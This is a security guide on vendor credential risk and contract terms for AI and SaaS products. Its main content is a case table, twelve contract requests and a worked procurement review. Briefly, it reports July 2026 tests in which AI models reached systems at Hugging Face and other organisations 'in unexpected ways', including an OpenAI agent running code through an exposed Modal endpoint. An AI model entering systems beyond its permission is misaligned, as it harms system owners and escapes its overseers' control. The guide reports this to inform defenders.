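Six large AI companies promised outside audits in an accord they signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

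On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then.

The published commitments address only access by the models themselves. The controls are supposed to stop models from entering digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", as happened in the tests disclosed in July. The commitments don't mention staff logins, contractors' accounts, keys to the model weights or tokens for customers' systems. The companies may include these in their standards, but a customer shouldn't assume they will.

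Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the audits or what makes an auditor independent. So two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. The reports go to the board committee, and nothing announced so far gives customers a right to read them. From January, a customer of one of the six can ask who the auditor is, whether the audit covers access by people and service accounts, and whether a summary is available.

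### Contract terms that give evidence force

A vendor can refuse a live test unless the contract provides for one. Salesloft's standard *Drift Information Security Addendum*, in a May 2024 version still on the company's website in 2026, entitled customers only to weaker kinds of evidence. Once a year, at no cost to Drift, they could assess its security by sending a written questionnaire and requesting documents, and Drift had 30 days to reply. They could also get the SOC 2 report and a summary of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in.

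Four further terms matter for access:

| Term | Drift's addendum | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right to logs | Drift keeps logs until six months after the contract and links them to a customer "where possible" | An export, within 24 hours of a request, of every use of a credential that reaches the customer's data |
| Notice of a breach | Drift has a process to notify customers "where appropriate", with no deadline | Notice within 24 hours of suspecting that someone has stolen such a credential |
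| Duties for the vendor's suppliers | No specific promise | The same access and notice duties for every supplier that can reach the customer's data or credentials |
| Revocation when the contract ends | Deletion of customer content, with written confirmation on request | A list of all credentials for the customer's systems, with the time each one stopped working |

A notice period needs a specific length and a clear starting point. P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software suppliers, calls for "timely" notification in *G.3 Manage suppliers*, which leaves the same gap as IAM-07. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, learned of the Drift problem on 23 August 2025, three days after Salesloft detected it. A 24-hour deadline starting at detection would have given Workday two more days. The copying had already ended by then, but two extra days help a company that has to replace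 passwords in stolen records.

Duties also have to extend to the vendor's own suppliers. Before the breach, Salesloft said its contracts with suppliers contained obligations at least equivalent to those it owed its customers, "as applicable". A customer can ask for a list of the suppliers these obligations don't apply to. The makers of free software in the build pipeline sign no contract, so the contract term should make the vendor responsible for pinning versions and keeping credentials out of the software's reach.

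Both sides can easily neglect the end of a contract. Drift's addendum allowed 180 days before permanent deletion of the customer's content, unless the customer asked sooner, and made no separate promise about tokens for the customer's other systems. A customer should revoke those tokens on its own side the day it leaves. It should then ask the vendor to try each one and show that it fails, which also tests whether the revocation worked.

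Vendors can reasonably resist some of this. Raw logs from a shared system can contain other customers' data and reveal how the vendor detects intruders. Early notice can be wrong, as Salesloft's first notice about Drift was. A small vendor can't dictate terms to Amazon or to the developer whose model it rents. Live tests also take time. If each of 3,000 customers wants a two-hour session every year, the vendor needs 6,000 hours a year, which is the work of more than three full-time employees. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for small firms would leave gaps across the market.

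Most of these objections allow a compromise. The vendor can filter the logs by customer, label an early notice as provisional, and disclose which suppliers have refused its terms. It can run one revocation test each quarter, let several customers attend, and let one of them choose which credential to test. Proof of revocation at the end of a contract is the hardest term to refuse because of cost, since a vendor that knows which of a customer's credentials it holds can produce the list in minutes.

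## What the cases have in common, and the controls a customer should request

"Observed" in the last column marks a control that limited the harm in practice. "Inferred" marks one that would probably have done so.

| Case | Credential misused | What it reached | How long it worked | Who noticed | Control | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Customers' OAuth tokens | Sales records and support cases at several hundred firms | About 12 days | Salesloft | IP allowlist | Observed at Okta |
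| Gainsight | OAuth tokens issued between 2017 and 2023 | Customers' Salesforce accounts | About four weeks after the first test | Salesforce | Expiry or yearly rotation | Inferred |
| Vercel | Token from one employee's grant to Context.ai | Readable keys of some Vercel customers | Unknown, perhaps two months | Vercel | Approval before staff connect an application | Inferred |
| Trivy | Service account and credentials missed in a clean-up | Secrets in other companies' pipelines | At least three weeks after the clean-up | The Trivy team | Revoking everything at once | Inferred |
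| LiteLLM | Publishing token | Machines that installed the altered versions | Altered versions online for 2 hours 32 minutes | An outside engineer | Pinned versions | Observed among users of the official image |
| OpenCode Console | Customers' model keys, probably | Model use at the customers' expense | At least one night | Users with spending alerts, and OpenCode | Hard spending cap | Inferred |
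| METR | Model key | About $600,000 worth of model use | Three weeks | METR | Spending cap, which that key didn't allow | Inferred |
| Smithery | Hosting token | 3,243 applications | Up to four days in researchers' hands | GitGuardian | Token limited to uploads | Inferred |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A contractor's access, by the group's account | Use of a restricted model | At least 14 days | A reporter | Permission checked for each model | Inferred |
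| Mixpanel | Unknown, after a fraudulent text message | Names and email addresses | Unknown | Mixpanel | Little data in the vendor's hands | Observed: no keys to lose |
| July 2026 tests | Credentials exposed online, among other routes | Systems at Hugging Face and other organisations | Earliest case unnoticed for at least 84 days | Hugging Face, and Anthropic's review | No outgoing connections by default | Inferred |

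Only three of the eleven rows rest on an observed result, and none of those results came from a controlled test. In four rows (Gainsight, LiteLLM, Smithery and Mythos), an outsider noticed the problem before the company whose credential or account was involved. A customer therefore shouldn't count on the vendor to spot a theft first.

### Where the pattern holds and where it breaks

In most of the cases, an unauthorized party used a valid credential, often from an address the credential's owner had never used, and the credential gave more access than the task required. Drift and Gainsight are the clearest examples of unfamiliar addresses, and Smithery's hosting token is the clearest example of excess access.

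Several cases fit this pattern only in part. The altered Trivy ran inside its victims' own pipelines, so an address check would not have stopped it from reading their secrets. The key stolen from METR was used to call models, as such keys are meant to be, but nothing limited how much it could be used. If somebody had deliberately given the Mythos contractor's firm permission to use the model, the only problem was who used it.

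Two cases don't fit the pattern. The Cloudflare leak between customers came from a memory fault and involved no credential. One route in the July tests needed no credential either, so controls on credentials would not have blocked it. Willison (2026) quotes Akshat Bubna, technology chief of the cloud company Modal, as saying that a Modal customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code, and that OpenAI's agent used it. Bubna added that Modal's own isolation held.

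These cases also can't show how common the pattern is among breaches in general, because all of them are about access to begin with.

### Data, money and use of a model

| What was lost | Examples | Can anyone undo it? | Who could have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Drift, Gainsight, Vercel | No, though the owner can replace any secrets in it | Vendor and customer |
| Money | OpenCode Console | Sometimes, by refund | Mostly the customer, with a cap |
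| Use of a model | Mythos | No | The developer and its contractor |

A cap on charges set beforehand protects a customer better than a promised refund, which depends on the vendor's goodwill. OpenCode said after its breach that reimbursements for unauthorised charges were still under way, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*. A similar theft hit Zeabur, a Taiwanese cloud platform that also stored customers' model keys. Its founder apologised and promised compensation, according to the OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026).

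Customers' ability to protect themselves varied just as much. Any Drift customer could have restricted the token to approved IP addresses, as Okta did. Smithery users had no control over the shared hosting token and could only limit the harm by storing keys there that gave little access.

### Twelve requests, in order of priority

The inventory comes first because the other requests depend on it. Limits that work without anybody watching come next, because the thief exported Cloudflare's support cases in less than four minutes. Requests about the vendor's internal systems come later because they are harder for a customer to check. If the product is an agent that can send messages or change records, request 11 moves up to third place. The deadlines are starting points for negotiation.

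#### 1. Inventory and owners

*The vendor shall give the customer, before launch and every quarter, a list of all accounts and credentials that can reach the customer's data, with the permissions, storage location, expiry date and named owner of each.*

As evidence, the customer should ask for the list and an export from the vendor's cloud platform, which also shows accounts the vendor has forgotten. Attackers used forgotten credentials to get into Klue and back into Trivy, and OpenCode's keys were in a system it was retiring. After its key was stolen, METR shut down old infrastructure. A vendor that considers the full list confidential can instead list the credentials that give access to the customer's systems.

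#### 2. Scope

*The vendor shall request only the permissions that each feature needs, list them by feature, and keep the other features working if the customer refuses some.*

The customer can check this in a trial by withholding one permission. The "Allow All" grant to Context.ai and the Smithery token show the risk of broad access. Connecting fewer accounts limits what an attacker can reach. Larsen and colleagues report that the stolen Drift Email tokens could open only the mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift, not others at the same companies. If the vendor offers only one broad permission, the customer can create a separate user in its sales platform, give that user access to only the relevant records, and connect the product as that user.

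#### 3. Place of use

*The vendor shall call the customer's systems only from listed addresses that no other company uses, and shall announce changes at least 14 days ahead.*

The best evidence is a failed test call from an unlisted address. Of the twelve requests, this one has the strongest support, because the control stopped a stolen Drift token at Okta. Okta points out that Salesloft and Gainsight had both declared their address ranges before the thefts, so other customers could have used them too. Token binding is a good substitute. If the vendor supports neither, an alert on new addresses is better than nothing, but somebody has to read it in time.

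#### 4. Lifetime

*The vendor shall use access tokens that expire within an hour and single-use refresh tokens that expire after 30 days without use, and shall replace any fixed key at least every 90 days.*

A customer should ask the vendor for the creation date of the oldest credential still in use. Tokens that were years old made the Gainsight theft possible. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data that malware had stolen from 5,871 computers and found thousands of unexpired session tokens and dozens of valid API keys. If the vendor can handle only a fixed key, the customer can replace it on a set date.

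#### 5. Revocation

*Within one hour of the customer's request or of a suspected theft, the vendor shall revoke every credential that reaches the customer's data, before it issues any replacement, and shall test that each one fails.*

A timed demonstration of revoking a test credential is enough. The Trivy clean-up failed because some old credentials still worked. After its model key was stolen, METR revoked all of the researcher's access and replaced every credential on the affected server, not only the stolen key. As a fallback, the customer can cut the connection from its own side, but it needs a list of where to do so.

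#### 6. Notice

*The vendor shall tell the customer within 24 hours of suspecting the theft of a credential that reaches the customer's data, name the credential and the systems it opens, and pass on the affected records as soon as it has them.*

Ask for a dated timeline of the vendor's last incident, or have the vendor send a test message to the customer's security contact.

The last part of the sentence matters because early notices often contain little. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) reports that OpenAI heard of the Mixpanel breach 16 days before it received the affected records. Mercor emailed its experts in early April, but its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which followed the completed investigation, is dated 25 June, 93 days after the altered LiteLLM appeared. The notice describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool, apparently a mix-up with Trivy.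 If the vendor won't accept a deadline, the customer can subscribe to its security bulletins.

#### 7. Logs

*The vendor shall record every use of a credential that reaches the customer's data, keep the records for 12 months, and let the customer's own software retrieve them within 24 hours.*

To check this, the customer does something unusual in a test account and looks for it in the exported log. Wide log searches can also reveal other incidents. When Vercel searched its logs in April, it also found a few customer accounts with signs of a separate compromise that had started outside its systems.

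Without such records, a customer may be unable to explain unusual activity on its account. In August 2026 the consultant Grant De Swardt noticed Claude usage rising on an account that was not in use, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers*. Anthropic agreed that something was wrong but didn't provide the itemised list De Swardt asked for. A customer can fall back on the log of its own sales or email platform, which can record the vendor's calls even if the vendor doesn't cooperate.

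#### 8. Tenant isolation

*The vendor shall run each customer's programs under an account that cannot open another customer's data, and shall list every shared account that can.*

The evidence is a demonstration with two test customers and a recent report from outside testers. Smithery, DigitalOcean and Replicate each had a shared credential that reached across customers. A vendor that can't separate its customers may be able to install the product in the customer's own cloud account. Context.ai's *Security Update* states that the theft did not affect its business product, which runs in customers' environments. A customer that hosts the product this way has to maintain the environment, which a small firm may not do well.

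#### 9. Pipeline accounts

*The vendor shall test its software with accounts that cannot publish it, fix outside tools to versions identified by hash, and require a second person's approval for every release.*

A customer can ask the vendor to demonstrate that a test release stops for approval. The LiteLLM case is a reason to request separate accounts and pinned versions, and Aqua Security's separate pipeline kept the altered Trivy out of its commercial product. A customer that installs the vendor's software itself can pin the version and wait a few days before installing each update. With a hosted service, the customer's only fallback is to store fewer credentials there.

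#### 10. Staff access

*No employee or contractor of the vendor shall open the customer's content without a stated reason, a second person's approval and an expiry time, or keep the vendor's credentials on a personal device or server.*

The Vercel and Mythos cases both began with one person's access. In the METR case, a researcher's personal server held the stolen key. METR has since tightened its rules on keeping credentials outside its own systems, and it reviews the security of applications that researchers want to make public. A customer should ask how often the vendor's staff opened customers' content in the past year and who approved it. If the vendor has no approval system, a shorter retention period leaves its staff with less to open.

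#### 11. Agents

*Each agent shall act under its own identity and within the permissions of the employee it serves, and shall change records or send data outside the company only where the customer has allowed it.*

The test uses two employees with different permissions and checks that the database refuses the one who lacks access. The evidence for this request comes mainly from simulations and the July tests, with less from agents doing office work. Even so, a customer can easily fall back on an agent that has read-only access and drafts messages for a person to send.

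#### 12. Exit

*On the day the contract ends, the vendor shall revoke its credentials for the customer's systems and list when each one stopped working, and within 30 days it shall delete every stored copy, including copies in backups and retired systems.*

The list and a failed test call are the evidence. Drift's standard terms contained no such promise about tokens. A customer that can't get this clause should revoke every connection itself and replace every key it has given the vendor.

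### What only the customer can do

A contract cannot make up for access that the customer grants carelessly. The customer decides which secrets a vendor gets, approves the scopes, enters the vendor's addresses in its own platforms, and sets a spending cap on each model key.

METR sorts its data and credentials into four levels of sensitivity. The stolen key belonged to the second-lowest level and gave access only to public models, because METR kept keys for unreleased models behind separate barriers. The thief used a lot of model access but learned nothing confidential. But sorting works only if the labels are right. METR later discovered that data from sensitive models had accidentally ended up in a database meant for less sensitive material. A bug could have exposed that data, but an independent researcher reported it, and METR found no sign that attackers had exploited the bug.

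Support tickets need a separate rule to keep secrets out of them. Many of Drift's customers learned from the theft that their tickets contained secrets, and Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that most of them searched the stolen text and warned the people affected. Keeping the secrets out is much easier. An employee who has to show a vendor a failing request can create a key for that one case and revoke it when the case closes. Old tickets are worth searching too. Cloudflare lets its customers download their tickets and recommends checking those held by every other supplier.

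The customer should also rehearse cutting a vendor off. Cloudflare had to do more than revoke one token in August 2025. It disabled Drift's user account, revoked the application's identifier and secrets, and removed Salesloft's programs and browser extensions from its computers. It also disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce and reconnected them one at a time with new secrets. A smaller rehearsal could go like this:

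1. List everything that gives the vendor access, including keys that other administrators added.
2. On a quiet morning, cut all of it and time how long that takes.
3. Ask the vendor to try each connection, and check that it fails.
4. Note which work stops and how staff can do it by hand.
5. Reconnect with new credentials.

The time in the second step is the customer's own revocation time, R. If revocation takes six hours because only one person knows the password and that person is on a plane, it's better to find out in a rehearsal than during an incident.

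In a real incident, the last step needs more care. While METR was under attack in May, it took a faulty service offline as a precaution and brought it back a few days later without noticing the fault.

### One review from start to finish

Suppose a wholesaler of laboratory equipment has 200 employees, 40 of them in sales. It wants an AI assistant that prepares salespeople for customer meetings. The vendor asks to read and send email for all 200 employees and to read and edit every sales record. The wholesaler has one full-time administrator and no security staff.

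The administrator first works out what the task needs. Only the salespeople will use the assistant, and it has to read customers' emails and contracts but doesn't have to send or change anything. The administrator can therefore exclude 160 mailboxes and all write permissions before the vendor answers any questions.

The first requests are for scope, place of use, lifetime and revocation, plus a short inventory of the credentials that open the wholesaler's systems. The administrator can check most of these answers without trusting the vendor. The vendor replies within a week:

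| Request | Vendor's answer | Wholesaler's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Two tokens, one for email and one for sales records | Accept |
| Scope | Sales records can be read-only; email access covers a whole mailbox | Use a separate, limited user for the sales records; rethink email |
| Place of use | Four fixed addresses | Enter them in the sales platform, which supports this; the email platform does not |
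| Lifetime | One-hour access tokens, single-use refresh tokens | Accept |
| Revocation | Within one working day | Accept, because the wholesaler can cut the connection itself |
| Notice | "Without undue delay" | Accept the standard term and subscribe to bulletins |
| Logs | Only on a more expensive plan | Use the sales platform's own log |
| Isolation, pipeline and staff access | A SOC 2 report that ended five months ago | Read its scope and exceptions; ask for no live test |
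| Agents | Automatic sending is optional | Turn it off |

Email is harder to secure. A salesperson's mailbox also receives password resets and login links, so a thief who can read it may get into other accounts, and the email platform can't restrict the token to the vendor's IP addresses. The administrator therefore sets up one shared mailbox, which no account uses as its recovery address, and connects only that to the assistant. Salespeople forward customers' emails to it. The assistant will miss emails that nobody forwards, and the salespeople will complain, but the token opens one mailbox instead of 200.

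The vendor next tests the address limit during a video call by trying to open the sales records from a computer that isn't on the list. The attempt succeeds because the administrator had set the limit on the wrong user. After the correction, a second attempt fails, and the log shows the refusal. A month later, the wholesaler rehearses cutting off access, which takes 25 minutes and reveals a browser extension that two salespeople had installed.

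The marketing team wants to use the same product for a simpler task, rewriting text from the public catalogue. The team won't connect any applications or upload anything confidential. A thief who got into this account would find only product descriptions that are already on the website. The administrator therefore drops the requests for an address list, isolation tests, log exports, staff approvals and agent controls, and keeps a login through the company's identity provider, a spending cap if the price depends on use, and deletion of the data when use ends. This review takes half an hour. The use stays low-risk only while nobody connects a mailbox, so the administrator also blocks staff from connecting applications without approval.

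The wholesaler should decline the product if a thief could use a stolen token from any IP address to reach data the wholesaler can't risk losing, and the wholesaler couldn't quickly stop it. In this example, that would be true if the vendor insisted on reading and sending everyone's email, connected from changing IP addresses, and needed a week to revoke a token that the wholesaler couldn't cut off itself. The wholesaler would also have good reason to decline if the vendor refused to say which credentials it holds.

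A missing certificate is a weaker reason to reject a vendor. Salesloft held several certificates before the Drift theft, and a young vendor that has none but can only read a few records may put the wholesaler at less risk than a certified vendor with access to every mailbox.

### What large and small customers can get

Large customers can credibly threaten to leave a vendor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the Mercor breach. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. Both companies acted after the data had been taken. Okta is a better model because it set its requirements beforehand, though some of its suppliers still don't meet them.

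A small customer has much less leverage, which is clearest in disputes over money. The stolen Google key that led to a bill of more than $82,000 belonged to three developers in Mexico. According to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, they tried to negotiate, but they say Google has not offered to adjust the bill. A company that spends millions a year with Google would probably have an account manager to call.

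Much of what protects a small customer needs no negotiation, however:

| Need | What is available on standard terms |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Permission settings in the customer's own email and sales platforms |
| Place of use | The vendor's published addresses and the platform's address limits |
| Lifetime | Rules that a platform imposes on all its partners, such as Salesforce's since May 2026 |
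| A limit on losses | Hard spending caps at the model provider |
| Notice | Public bulletins, and alerts from the companies that issued the keys |
| Evidence | SOC 2 reports and published descriptions of controls |
| Exit | A monthly contract, and revocation from the customer's own side |

Platform rules do the most to narrow the gap between large and small customers. When Salesforce requires its partners to use single-use refresh tokens, a shop with five employees benefits as much as a bank, and neither has to request the control.

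Published descriptions of controls help customers choose between vendors, but they need careful reading. METR (2026) published its controls on 17 February. It collects logs from most of its platforms in one place, escalates alerts that nobody resolves within 12 hours, and has security tests and audits at least once a year. That is more detail than many vendors offer to paying customers. Yet its model key was stolen the next month. The published rules covered compromised accounts, unauthorised access to data and odd behaviour on devices, and heavy use of a model key didn't clearly fall under any of these. A small customer can ask about such gaps by email, and a specific question is more likely to get a useful answer than a long questionnaire.

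Small customers can also combine their requests. If ten firms that use the same assistant all ask for a list of fixed addresses, the vendor has to do the work only once. Small customers can also disconnect more easily. A firm with 40 users can stop using a product within a day, while a large company may have built it into hundreds of processes. A small customer that has rehearsed the cut-off can disconnect at the first sign of trouble, without waiting for an explanation.
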